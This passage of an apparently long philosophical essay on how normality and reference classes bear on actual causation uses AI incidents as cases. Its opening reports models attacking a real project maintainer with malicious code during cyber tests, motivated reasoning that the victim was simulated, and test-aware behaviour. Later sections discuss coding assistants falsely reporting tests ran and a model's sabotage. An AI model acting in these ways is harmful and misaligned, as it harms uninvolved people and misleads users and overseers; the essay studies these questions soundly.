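Ten models, not including GPT-6 Astra, went through 225 replays each. They continued the attack in 42% of all replays, counting those in which the model only prepared for one. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it.

A second experiment tested whether the behavior was specific to this incident. It placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts, and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Among the more recent Claude models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of its runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-5.5 never did so either.

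### Which defaults the evidence can fill in

None of these experiments gives a rate for the pretraining text. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored models that reason toward whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no detailed information about the training and call their evidence indirect.

There is a partial substitute for training records. After separate incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning environments and many tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. That is about 1 in 120 million transcripts, but only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look, and the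 rate among those is 1 in 2.3 million.

Both figures understate how often the models would choose to attack an outsider, and the default for $C$ has to be the frequency of that choice. The search counted only attacks that reached a real system, so it would have missed a model that made the same choice by attacking a simulated outsider during training.

Deployment logs are even harder to use. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI said its test conditions did not reflect how Mythos 5 is used commercially. Even an exact rate from customers' ordinary work would therefore describe different situations from those in the test, much as chatbot logs do for a coding agent.

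UK AISI's *Incident Report* on the original test counts 10 runs out of 122, across several models, in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of 21%. That rate covers several kinds of misconduct. The campaign against this maintainer took place in one run, or about 2% of the 43.

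Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer in about 2% of runs from the start of the challenge, but in all 25 of the fully clarified replays from the moment before submission. The second rate is so high because the situation it covers includes everything the model had already done, such as choosing the project and preparing the malicious code. Using that rate as the default would make the final step of an attack normal because the earlier steps had come first.

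To compare the model's attack with the evaluators' decision, we also need a normal rate $n$ at which evaluators give models real internet access. Anthropic notes that this access was standard for AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, so $n$ is close to 1 if we take AISI's practice in July as the norm and close to 0 if we take its later practice. The table shows which cause is greater on the probabilistic measures for two invented values of $n$, 0.9 and 0.05.

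| Default for the attack | Rate | $n = 0.9$ | $n = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's searched transcripts | about 1 in 120 million | the attack | the attack |
| Seven other models, simulated challenges | 6.9% on average | the attack | internet access |
| Mythos 5, original test, any unsanctioned action | 21% | the attack | internet access |
| Mythos 5, simulated challenges | 60% | the attack | internet access |
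| Mythos 5, replays from just before submission | about 100% | internet access | internet access |

If giving models internet access is routine, the model's attack is the greater cause under every default except the replays, even though Mythos 5 attacked in most of the simulated challenges. If it is unusual, the evaluators' decision is the greater cause under every default except the searched transcripts. The default for the evaluators therefore matters at least as much as the default for the model. The witness rule gives stranger results when $n = 0.9$, counting only the attack as a cause under the first three defaults and neither act under the last two.

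### Did the newer models improve?

Most of the 6.9% average for the other models comes from GPT-6 Astra, which might act differently in a real test. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. Without Astra, the average falls to 2.7%, and with $n = 0.05$ the attack becomes the greater cause. Here the difference between two fairly low rates changes the verdict because the other cause is about as rare.

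Other features of the experiment could make the average too low. Opus 4.8 reached its limit on text length before the test had finished in 153 of 200 runs. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm to outsiders, so they might attack more often where attacking is easier.

The low rates for newer Claude models also have two possible explanations. As XenoSpectrum notes, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognized the test. The newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test in their reasoning much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs.

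Later evidence does not settle the matter. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 showed signs of letting test awareness affect a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema finds little or no estimate from Anthropic of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

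The difference between these explanations is crucial for anyone deciding whether to trust the newer models. It matters much less to the verdict on Mythos 5 if internet access was routine. With $n = 0.9$, the evaluators' decision would be the greater cause only if the other models' true average exceeded 90%, rather than 6.9%.

How we describe the act could change its rate far more. Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a simulated character planted for the exercise. Tricking a simulated character may be normal and permitted in a cybersecurity exercise, but tricking an uninvolved person is neither. If we use the model's description to choose the reference class, the attack might look ordinary.

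But its reasons for that description were poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, though many human developers also keep such a file in their projects. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification across the models' answers, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They interpret this as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches conclusions that would make its current approach acceptable. A reference class built on those conclusions would make the attack seem normal because the model had reasoned badly about whom it was attacking.

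## Do people hold the habitual or the exceptional actor responsible?

Experiments on how people assign causes are part of the case for connecting causation with normality. Finding that people rate rare acts as greater causes than common ones would support the measures on which rarity increases an act's causal strength. But participants gave the higher causal rating to a person who did something for the first time in some experiments, and to a person who did the same thing constantly in others.

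### The pen case and its follow-up

In Knobe and Fraser's pen case, a professor and an administrative assistant each took a pen. Professors and assistants both usually took pens, but only assistants were allowed to. Participants saw the professor, not the assistant, as the cause of the resulting problem. *Causal Stories*, a collection of such cases, also lists "no" as the majority answer to whether the assistant caused the problem.

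Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) explain in *Two types of typicality* that the story tests the philosopher Julia Driver's suggestion that people might single out rule-breakers because breaking a rule is unusual. The result counts against her suggestion, but it doesn't rule out that rarity has an effect of its own.

Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby looked for that effect by making it unusual for assistants to take pens. They expected the assistant's causal rating to be higher than in Knobe and Fraser's study, but it wasn't. They then compared the professor's ratings in the two studies, found a significant difference, and concluded that frequency does matter. This is weak evidence, because they had not predicted that difference, the participants were students in two countries, and one study had only 18 participants. Even so, the main researchers in the debate, including Hitchcock and Knobe,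 came to agree that people see an act as more of a cause if it is forbidden or unusual.

### A person's habits and a group's habits

Sytsma and colleagues objected that nobody had separated agent-level from population-level norms. For example, if 90% of the philosophy professors at a university almost never smoke during seminar breaks but one professor nearly always does, her smoking is normal for her but abnormal for her department.

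They predicted that a group's habits would make no difference to causal ratings, because "everybody was doing it" is a poor excuse. They expected a person's own habits to matter, but in the opposite direction to what normality theories predict. If a habitual jaywalker and an occasional one each cause an accident, the habitual one seems more to blame, because the habit made an eventual accident more likely. Six online studies tested these predictions with versions of the pen case.

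| Study | Participants | What the story varied | Who got higher causal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | Group's habits, with a rule about pens | No significant effect of habits |
| 2 | 183 | Group's habits, without a rule | No significant effect of habits |
| 3 | 216 | Person's habits, with a rule | People acting as they usually did |
| 4 | 167 | Person's habits, without a rule | People acting as they usually did |
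| 5 | 198 | Person's habits, in a rewritten story | People acting as they usually did |
| 6 | 760 | Both kinds of habit, in 16 combinations | People acting as they usually did, whatever their group did |

In one version of the third study, the professor broke the rule but rarely took pens, while the assistant had permission and took them often. Participants rated the assistant higher, so in this case the habit affected their ratings more than the broken rule did.

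The original story was flawed because hours passed between the taking of the pens and the problem, so participants could have assumed that a habitual pen-taker had come back for more. The fifth study removed the delay and got the same result. The sixth study was also large enough to make its null result for group habits informative. If its ratings varied about as much as in similar studies, with a standard deviation of around 2 on a seven-point scale, it would probably have detected a half-point effect.

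If people judged trained models as these participants judged pen-takers, they would see an assistant's latest false report as more of a cause when its logs contained many earlier ones, regardless of its competitors' records. They would also see Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage in Lynch and colleagues' research scenario as more of a cause because Gemini did it in more than half of its runs. Under the witness rule with Gemini's own record as the default, the same sabotage would not count as a cause.

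A person's habits don't always matter, though. In *Following the FAD*, by Livengood, Sytsma and Rose, a worker named Lauren logs into a computer system that crashes if anyone logs in. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that she caused the crash.

| What the story said about logging in | No rule mentioned | Rule added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about frequency | 2.70 | 5.56 |
| Lauren usually does it | 2.36 | 5.92 |
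| Lauren rarely does it | 2.93 | 5.72 |
| Her colleagues usually do it | 2.89 | 6.02 |
| Her colleagues rarely do it | 2.96 | 5.82 |

Neither kind of frequency made a notable difference, but the rule raised every average by about three points. Sytsma and colleagues had expected people to hold a habitual actor more responsible if the actor could foresee harm. Participants may have assumed that Lauren didn't know about the fault, in which case logging in every day would not seem reckless.

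### When the rare act gets the higher rating

In *I know what you did last summer (and how often)*, Kirfel and Lagnado (2019) got the opposite result with a story about two office workers. Participants watched an animation of a week in which one worker used a coffee machine or a microwave every day and the other used one only on Friday. On Fridays the building saved power, so running two machines at once caused a power failure. On average, participants gave the Friday-only worker a causal rating of 5.52 out of 7 and the daily user 4.54.

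The story varied how often each worker acted, so the frequency is agent-level and the result conflicts directly with the pen studies. One possible reason is that a habitual pen-taker may have helped run down the supply before the day of the problem, while coffee made on Tuesday did not contribute to Friday's power failure. A coding assistant's false reports partly resemble both cases. Earlier reports did not help mislead this user, but each risked misleading someone, much as each crossing is a risk for the habitual jaywalker.

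Kirfel and Lagnado have a different explanation, based on what the workers know. The Friday-only worker has seen the colleague use a machine all week and can expect two machines to be running. The daily user has no such warning. Participants agreed more strongly that the Friday-only worker knew what the daily user would do (a rating of 5.83) than that the daily user knew what the Friday-only worker would do (2.37).

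In their second experiment, the workers were on separate floors and had never met. The Friday-only worker no longer got a significantly higher causal rating. In a third experiment, another colleague used the second machine from Monday to Thursday, so using it was common in the office but new for the person who did it on Friday. That person still got the higher rating (5.05 compared with 4.48), but the gap was smaller than in the first experiment. Among the 98 participants who thought both workers equally expected the other machine to be in use, the gap was 0.29 points and not significant. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the group is small and was selected by its members' own answers.

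*Statistical norm effects in causal cognition* (Kirfel and Lagnado, 2018) reports an earlier experiment that varied the drivers' knowledge of the harm itself. Two drivers fill a town's two central parking spaces on a Friday and block a delivery truck that needs one of them. One driver parks there every day, and the other parks there only that once. When a sign warned drivers about the truck, participants gave the occasional parker 6.07 out of 10 and the regular one 4.86. Without the sign, the ratings did not differ significantly.

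These findings are a problem for any rule that turns a rate into a degree of causation regardless of who knew the rate. If a user has seen an assistant invent test results before, they can foresee another false report, so people might assign them more of the causal responsibility for not checking. The same rate might make no difference when the user has never seen the logs and so can't foresee the false report. Most users haven't seen them, because developers keep their logs private.

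The drivers' habits also had no significant effect on how participants rated them when the harm was uncertain. In this second parking experiment, with 735 participants, the truck could come on any day, on average once every nine days or once every four weeks. False test reports often have uncertain consequences too, since the tests might have passed if someone had run them. People may therefore care less about how unusual a false report was when judging responsibility for a later software failure than for the user's false belief, which follows directly from the report and the failure to check.

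### When either act would have been enough

Icard and colleagues' measure, $\kappa$, implies that rarity lowers an act's causal strength when either of two acts would have been enough to produce the outcome, and their experiments supported this. Kirfel and Lagnado's 2018 parking study gives some independent support. In one version, the truck needed both spaces, so either driver alone would have blocked it. Participants rated the regular parker 6.66 out of 10 and the occasional one 6.16. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and it fell just short of significance among participants who read that the drivers knew about the truck.

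However, Justin Sytsma ran four studies and failed to reproduce Icard and colleagues' findings. Sytsma (2019), in *The Effects of Single versus Joint Evaluations on Causal Attributions*, investigates a difference in method that might explain the failure. Icard and colleagues asked each participant about one person, while Sytsma asked about both. This format can matter. In another of Livengood and colleagues' stories, an unstable mainframe crashes because two people log in at once. The mainframe's average causal rating was 5.24 when participants also rated the two people and 3.17 when they rated only the mainframe. But Kirfel and Lagnado asked about both drivers and still found a difference between them, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

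The failed replications make it harder to predict how people would judge a coding assistant and an AI reviewer that both vouch for tests that never ran. On $\kappa$, whichever of the two usually tells the truth is the lesser cause, but it isn't clear that people would agree.

### What people mean by "caused"

These results have two main competing explanations. On the counterfactual account, which underlies $\kappa$, an abnormal act makes people imagine the normal alternative. If the outcome would not have happened then, the abnormal act looks like the cause. On the responsibility view, which Sytsma, Livengood and Rose defend, people who say "she caused it" usually mean something close to "she is responsible for it", so frequency matters only when it changes how responsible a person seems.

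Both the counterfactual account and the responsibility view explain why the professor gets a higher rating than the assistant in the original pen case. The pen studies that varied habits are harder to explain on the counterfactual account, because acting out of character should have made the alternative easier to imagine and so raised the rating. The responsibility view predicted those results. It can also accommodate the higher rating of the Friday-only worker, who could foresee the power failure and went ahead anyway. The counterfactual account can explain that rating by rarity alone, but needs an extra assumption to explain why the effect vanished when the workers were strangers.

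Sytsma (2020), in *Causation, Responsibility, and Typicality*, tested the responsibility view more directly by asking participants whether the people in these stories were responsible. The ratings followed the same pattern as the earlier causal ratings and did not differ significantly from them. When the story described the professor's own habits, those habits explained about 14% of the variation in the professor's responsibility ratings, and permission explained about 7%. When it described the habits of professors in general, permission explained 17% and the habits had no significant effect. The causal and responsibility ratings would match if people use "caused" to mean "is responsible for", but they would also match if the two judgments were distinct and depended on the same facts.

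In *Reversing the Norm Effect on Causal Attributions*, Schwenkler and Sytsma (2020) found that when an outcome is good, people see the person who followed the norm as more of a cause than the person who broke it. If abnormality affected causal judgments only by bringing alternatives to mind, people should still have rated the norm-breaker as more of a cause.

Some evidence favors the counterfactual account. Livengood and colleagues discuss an experiment by Kominsky and colleagues in which a player named Alex wins a game by flipping heads and rolling a high enough total on two dice. Participants agreed more that Alex won "because of the coin flip" when the dice had to total more than 2 than when they had to total more than 11. $\kappa$ predicts this, giving the coin a strength of about 0.99 in the first case and 0.51 in the second. Responsibility can't easily explain the difference, because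 people don't hold coins responsible.

Livengood and colleagues reply that "because" and "caused" are not interchangeable. The average answer was 4.03 when they asked whether the system crashed because Lauren logged in, and 2.70 when they asked whether she caused the crash. This shows that the wording matters, but it doesn't explain why the coin's rating depended on the dice.

Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, tested a more specific prediction of the model behind $\kappa$, that the effect of one factor's norm violation depends on how far the other factor also violates a norm. They found this pattern with moral norms in a study of 1,000 people and with norms about how things should work in a study of 3,000. Neither study varied how often anything happened, so the results support the model's structure but don't show whether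 a frequency can take the place of a norm.

Sytsma (2019) argues in *Structure and Norms* that rival explanations fit the wider pattern of results better than the counterfactual account does. According to one rival, people want to blame the rule-breaker and adjust their causal judgment to match. Livengood and colleagues tried to weaken that motive by asking about a person's action instead of the person. In the mainframe story, Jane breaks company policy by logging in, while Lauren follows it. Participants still rated Jane's action 5.56 and Lauren's 2.52. This doesn't rule out bias, since people who want to blame Jane can blame her action too.

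A further study removed the policy from the story, and both women's ratings were then 2.70. The policy had therefore raised Jane's rating and left Lauren's about the same. Livengood and colleagues conclude that Halpern and Hitchcock's theory would fit people's judgments better if it counted any permitted action as normal, regardless of its frequency. Under that change, every false report from a coding assistant instructed to report honestly would be abnormal, even if the assistant made one on every job.

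### Testing the two norms with an AI system

These stories are about people, and sometimes about machines such as the mainframe. No published experiment on causal judgments about AI agents seems to vary a system's own record separately from the record of comparable systems. It is therefore an open question whether the results for people also hold for AI agents.

People may think of a coding assistant as a product. An unusual false report would then look like a malfunction, and its rarity might make it seem more of a cause, as the counterfactual account predicts. But frequent false reports could also raise the assistant's causal rating, because a product that often fails looks defective. When Livengood and colleagues left out the company's policy, participants rated the unstable mainframe 6.44 out of 7, far higher than either person who had logged in.

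A suitable experiment could use the false test report. Participants would read that the assistant made the report and that the user, without checking it, came to believe the tests had run. They would also read how often this assistant makes such reports and how often comparable assistants do on similar jobs. Each rate would be either 1% or 40%, giving four versions, and in every version 30% of users would fail to check. Participants would then rate how much the assistant and the user each caused the false belief.

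The explanations make different predictions about the assistant's rating:

| Explanation | Its own rate rises from 1% to 40% | Other assistants' rate rises from 1% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual account, judging by its own record | Falls | No change |
| Counterfactual account, judging by its peers | No change | Falls |
| Responsibility view | Rises | No change |
| Kirfel and Lagnado's account | Falls relative to the user's, if the user knew | Falls relative to the user's, if the user knew and expected the same here |

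On $\kappa$, the predicted fall is from 0.99 to 0.72. A test of Kirfel and Lagnado's account would tell half the participants that the user had seen both rates before accepting the report, and the other half that only the developers had seen them. Another version could say that none of the assistant's earlier false reports had misled anyone. If a bad record still raised the assistant's rating, it could not be because people were counting harm it had already done.

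If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 500 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect of the assistant's own record. Testing whether the user's knowledge changes that effect by half a point would take about 2,000 participants. The mainframe's rating changed substantially when participants rated it alone, so some participants should rate only the assistant or only the user.

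Participants in the experiment should also rate the developer, who has no counterpart in the pen case. An assistant with no memory of earlier jobs can't notice its own habit, but the developer can find it in the logs. If people care about foreseeable harm, a 40% rate of false reports might raise the developer's rating more than the assistant's.

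## Can the choice of reference class be justified?

Experiments can show which default people use when they assign causes, but not which one they should use. Statistical methods rule out some bad choices, and a stated purpose narrows the choice further. Neither identifies a single reference class that everyone judging the same false report would have to accept.

### Borrowing a method from statistics

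Courts already face this problem. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill. To show that the spill doubled her risk, she needs a figure for her risk without it. She suggests the rate among women under fifty with no family history of cancer, while the defendant points out that she smokes. Using everything known about her leaves a class of one, which has no useful statistics. In the abstract of a longer essay, Cheng writes that without a principle for choosing, "statistics become manipulable".

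Cheng proposes treating the choice as model selection, which means deciding how complicated a formula to fit to data. If we plot students' grades against their hours of study, a straight line may miss a real bend, but a very flexible curve will follow chance variation in the data and predict other students' grades badly. A very narrow reference class has the same fault as the flexible curve. Statisticians have criteria that reward a good fit and penalize complexity, and Cheng argues that courts could use them to compare classes.

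One such criterion, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), is easy to apply to the invented company records. It is

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

where $k$ is the number of separate rates we estimate and $L$ is the probability of the recorded data given those rates. Lower is better. The records contain 5,000 coding turns with 100 false reports, 80 of them in the 100 turns where tests had failed and the user was in a hurry.

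| How we divide the coding turns | Rates | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 1 | 982.4 |
| Hurried turns and the rest | 2 | 364.0 |
| The same, with hurried turns split by odd or even minute | 3 | 365.8 |
| The same, with our report and the 20 hurried turns without a false report in a class of their own | 3 | 274.0 |

The second row does much better than the first, so the criterion supports a rate of 4 in 5 over 1 in 50. The third row assumes 41 false reports in 50 odd-minute turns and 39 in 50 even-minute turns. That split improves the fit slightly, but not enough to justify adding another rate.

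The last row is the gerrymandered class from earlier, and it comes out best. A class defined by its outcomes will always fit those outcomes well, so the method only works if we forbid such classes in advance.

Another difficulty is that the criterion favors narrower classes as the records grow. Suppose the false-report rate really were 82% in one programming language and 78% in another. With 100 hurried turns, AIC would be lower if we ignored the language, but with 10,000 it would be lower if we split the class by language. Narrowing the class is sensible for predicting the next report, but for a deterministic model it leads back to the single-prompt class, where nothing is abnormal.

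AIC also compares only models of the same data, so it can help us choose between all coding turns and only hurried ones as the reference class, but not between an assistant's logs and its competitors' records.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, considers Cheng's approach workable but recommends a simpler one. A feature is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome, and the right class contains the cases that share all the relevant features. For example, an American court estimated how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled on seven earlier flights by using the average amount found on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Shonubi's job as a toll collector would be irrelevant under Franklin's rule, because nobody had reason to think it was correlated with the amount of heroin carried.

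This doesn't help with overlapping classes, where Reichenbach's rule also failed. Franklin concedes that the problem is unsolved when one relevant feature raises the probability, another lowers it, and we have no figures for cases with both.

Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the single best class, but argues that a court only has to decide which side's proposal is better. This is reasonable when both sides can propose a class. In a dispute over a coding assistant, the developer has the logs, so the user may be unable to propose any class based on them.

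### Many cases are easier than one

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that the problem shrinks when we make predictions about many cases. Suppose two statistical models each estimate how likely a false report is on every job a company's assistant does. Both match the overall record, but they disagree about many individual jobs. The method for reconciling them works as follows:

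1. Find the jobs on which the two estimates differ by more than some margin $\epsilon$.
2. Divide these into jobs where the first model's estimate is higher and jobs where the second's is, and take the larger group.
3. Count how many jobs in that group ended in a false report. The models' average estimates for the group are more than $\epsilon$ apart, so at least one of them is off by more than $\epsilon/2$.
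4. Correct that model's estimates for the group, then start again.

For example, suppose the larger group contains 10% of all jobs, the two models' estimates for these jobs average 0.1 and 0.5, and 45% of these jobs ended in a false report. Raising the first model's estimates for these jobs by 0.35 reduces its average squared error over all jobs by $0.1 \times 0.35^2$, or about 0.012. Each correction reduces the error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

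The procedure also ends fairly quickly. In Roth and Tolbert's example, two models start with a squared error of at most 0.1 and must agree to within 0.05 on 95% of cases. Ignoring constant factors, reaching this agreement with 95% confidence takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points. So two models can't remain equally well supported while disagreeing substantially about a large share of cases. An insurer that handles thousands of complaints about false reports could use the procedure to settle on a set of rates.

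Our single report is harder because it may be among the 5% of cases on which the models' estimates still differ substantially. Even if the estimates are within 0.05 of each other, one might be 0.28 and the other 0.32. If 30% of users fail to check, the report is the greater cause on the first estimate, and the user's failure is the greater cause on the second. We can't tell from the outcome which estimate was right, since one false report is compatible with either.

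The method also assumes that the two models are predicting the same thing. Someone who judges the assistant against its own logs and someone who judges it against its competitors disagree about which frequency matters, even if they agree on what every frequency is. More data will not resolve that disagreement.

### Choosing by purpose

Perhaps the right reference class depends on why we want to know the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that people can make predictions and decisions without the concept of actual causation, and that its purpose is to pick out good targets for correction. Norms, both statistical and evaluative, determine which alternatives are relevant.

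A calculation shows when this supports the probabilistic measures. Suppose the assistant makes false reports on 40% of 1,000 jobs and users fail to check 30% of the time, so 120 users are misled. Lowering the rate of false reports by ten percentage points would spare 30 of them, while lowering the rate of failures to check by ten points would spare 40. Failure to check, the rarer cause, is therefore the better target, and it is also the greater cause on both measures. By the same argument, the right reference class is the jobs that the correction affects, because its benefit depends on how often each act will occur on those jobs.

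But it assumes that lowering either rate by a percentage point takes the same effort. If the same effort would instead halve either rate, each correction would spare 60 users and neither would be the better target. In practice, nobody can retrain every user, but a developer can change an assistant for everyone at once, so the assistant may be the better target however often it makes false reports.

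Correction also can't explain every causal judgment. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. People say Suzy's throw broke the bottle. But *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose* objects that someone who wants to keep the bottle intact has no more reason to stop Suzy than Billy, since stopping only one of them would not save it. Similarly, when the assistant and the AI reviewer both vouch for tests that never ran, correcting only one of them would leave the user just as misled.

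Tania Lombrozo suggests a different purpose. *Causal explanatory pluralism* (2010) introduces an "exportable dependence theory", on which people call something a cause when the outcome's dependence on it is likely to hold in other situations. *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* (2018) gives this some support. In its experiments, people were more willing to endorse causal claims about relationships that held across different circumstances, even when the relationships were equally strong overall.

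A false report misleads someone wherever users don't check, and a failure to check misleads someone wherever reports are false. To decide which dependence generalizes better, we again compare $a$ with $p$, but now across the settings where we hope to apply the lesson. A hospital and a games studio might therefore draw different lessons from the same incident.

Four common purposes suggest four different defaults:

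| Purpose | Whose behavior to count | In which situations |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a release | The release itself | Jobs that the repaired version will do |
| Tracing a fault to training | The same model just before the suspected stage | Prompts that reveal the fault |
| Comparing suppliers | Competing models | The buyer's own tasks |
| Judging what a user could expect | Assistants whose record the user knew about | Jobs like this one |

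The wrong default reference class can hide what someone is looking for. Compared with its record after reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating is ordinary, and there is nothing to trace. A buyer learns little from hearing that each supplier's assistant behaves as it usually does. For judging what a user could have expected, even accurate private logs are irrelevant, because the user could not have consulted them. Kirfel and Lagnado's experiments suggest that people care about what someone was in a position to know.

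Choosing a reference class by purpose is methodologically sound for the first three rows, where someone has a practical aim and can find out later whether the default helped. Different purposes can still give different answers about the same report, so an engineer can correctly call the false report ordinary while a buyer correctly calls it abnormal. If the purpose is to find out who is to blame, it isn't clear that frequency should matter at all.

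### The same dispute in medicine

Philosophers of medicine have argued for decades about a very similar choice. *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) defined health by statistically normal function. Roughly, an organ is healthy if its contribution to survival and reproduction is at least typical for a reference class, which for Boorse is an age group of one sex of a species. Bones that would be worryingly weak in a woman of thirty may be normal at eighty. Boorse wanted this definition to make disease a matter of biological fact, without value judgments.

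Elselijn Kingma replied in *What Is It to Be Healthy?* (2007) that the facts don't determine which classes to use, for example whether to divide people by how much they drink as well as by age and sex. A damaged liver that works about as well as is typical for heavy drinkers would count as healthy in that class. We reject the class because we already regard the damage as bad for the drinker. On Kingma's view, choosing the reference class therefore requires a value judgment, even if counting within it does not.

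Boorse's reply in *A Second Rebuttal on Health* (2014) is, roughly, that he was analyzing the concept medicine already uses, and that different reference classes would give a different concept. Our values may explain why we are interested in health rather than some other concept, but that doesn't make calling a particular liver diseased a value judgment.

Boorse's answer is a fair defense of a concept with a settled use. Pathologists routinely compare people by age and sex, and members of a species share a biological design. Nobody has an equally settled way of grouping AI models. Boorse's answer could be used for them if developers, courts and auditors adopted a standard class, but Kingma's argument would apply to their choice of that class.

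Nearly everyone gets some tooth decay, so it is hard to classify as a disease on a purely statistical account, as Boorse recognized. The same problem would arise if nearly every coding assistant made false reports, because we would still want to call that a fault.

### Does frequent deception earn an excuse?

On the probabilistic measures, the more often an assistant deceives, the smaller its share of the responsibility for each deception that depended on a user failing to check. To see how bad this incentive might be, we can divide responsibility in proportion to Beckers and Vennekens's scores, though they don't propose doing so. The table shows the results over 1,000 jobs, again assuming that 30% of users fail to check.

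| Jobs with a false report | Users misled | Assistant's share of each case | Cases charged to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 56% | 16.9 |
| 50% | 150 | 42% | 62.5 |
| 61% | 183 | 36% | 65.5 |
| 90% | 270 | 13% | 33.8 |

The developer's total responsibility rises with the rate of false reports until that rate reaches about 61%. Above that, the developer could reduce the harm it is held responsible for by making the assistant worse. Few assistants make false reports that often overall, but some do on particular kinds of task.

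A defender can reply that causal responsibility differs from blame, and that the developer of a habitually dishonest assistant can be highly blameworthy for other reasons. This reply answers the moral worry only if nobody uses the causal score to decide who is liable. The excuse also fits ordinary judgment poorly, since participants in the pen studies gave higher causal ratings to people who acted as they usually did.

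Manipulation is a more practical worry. Cheng points out that lawyers will propose plausible classes that help their side, not absurd ones such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, and a jury's intuition is of little use in choosing between plausible classes. A developer could cite 1 false report in 10,000 turns when selling an assistant and 4 in 5 hurried turns when a misled user complains, and both figures could be accurate. Holding the developer to the class it used in its advertising would be a modest safeguard, though it would also give the developer a reason to publish less.

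### Taking normality out of causation

Some philosophers would avoid the problem by leaving normality out of their accounts of causation. In *Cause without Default* (2017), Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue that defaults are unclear, don't solve the problems they were meant to solve, and don't fit the most plausible psychological account of how norms affect thinking. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, quotes their complaint that defaults "come close to a free parameter", which theorists can set to get the result they want.

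Blanchard and Schaffer propose choosing variables more carefully instead. Suppose some flowers die because nobody waters them. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people blame only the gardener. Blanchard and Schaffer would leave the Queen out of the model, because they think a model should include only possibilities that we take seriously. We then don't need to add that queens normally don't water flowers.

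For the coding assistant, an honest report and a user who checks are both serious possibilities, so both variables stay in the model and both acts are causes. The theory doesn't rank them, and the reference class no longer matters.

Fischer replies that deciding which possibilities are serious involves much the same judgments about what is normal. Someone who thinks it's the Queen's job to water the flowers would leave out the gardener. The bias would then be in the model itself, where it is harder to see.

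Fischer's main example is a dispute about deaths in the Mediterranean. Frontex, the European border agency, argued that rescue missions near Libya encouraged more dangerous crossings and linked them to the rise in deaths from 2015 to 2016. The research group Forensic Oceanography pointed to other reasons for the greater danger, such as the shortage of seaworthy boats, and treated rescue at sea as the normal condition, which states had abandoned in 2014. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what ought to be normal. If each side leaves out the variables it doesn't take seriously, we can't tell the two parts apart. Fischer would have both sides use one model with all the disputed variables and state their defaults separately.

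The same rule would help in a dispute about a false report. A developer who leaves the assistant's report out of the model might mean that an honest report would have made no difference to the user, or that false reports are so common that users should expect them. The command log and the user's behavior can help settle the first claim. The second depends on a default, which the developer would have to state and defend.

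McDonald's *Norms in Actual Causation* raises a more fundamental objection. An event can be statistically normal in one reference class and abnormal in another. So if causation depends on normality, either our interests determine the right class or causation is relative to a set of norms, some of which people made. Either way, causation depends at least partly on us, which conflicts with the ordinary view that it holds whatever anyone thinks.

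McDonald instead proposes causal relativism, the view that one event causes another relative to a range of alternative possibilities, and that no range is privileged. If the alternative is that the same user gets an honest report, the false report caused the user's false belief. If the alternative is that the user checks the false report, the failure to check caused the belief. Both causal relations are real, and norms only influence which one people mention.

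McDonald also argues that people have a concept of causation before they apply any norms. In one kind of experiment, a shape moves across a screen until it touches another, then stops as the other moves off. Viewers see the first as launching the second, unless there is a large enough gap between the shapes or delay before the second one moves. They need only one event to get this impression, whereas applying any norm requires comparing the event with others of its type. McDonald proposes that children start with a concept based on cues such as contact and timing, and that adults still refer to the same relation.

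This is more convincing for collisions than for our case, because a user's failure to check involves no physical contact and nobody can see it cause a belief. But under causal relativism, the false report is a cause of the user's belief, relative to an honest report, however many false reports are in the logs. The causal part of a charge of deception therefore doesn't depend on a reference class. Anyone who wants to divide responsibility between the report and the failure to check still has to decide how much weight to give each relation, and McDonald's theory doesn't settle that.

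### What each reply costs

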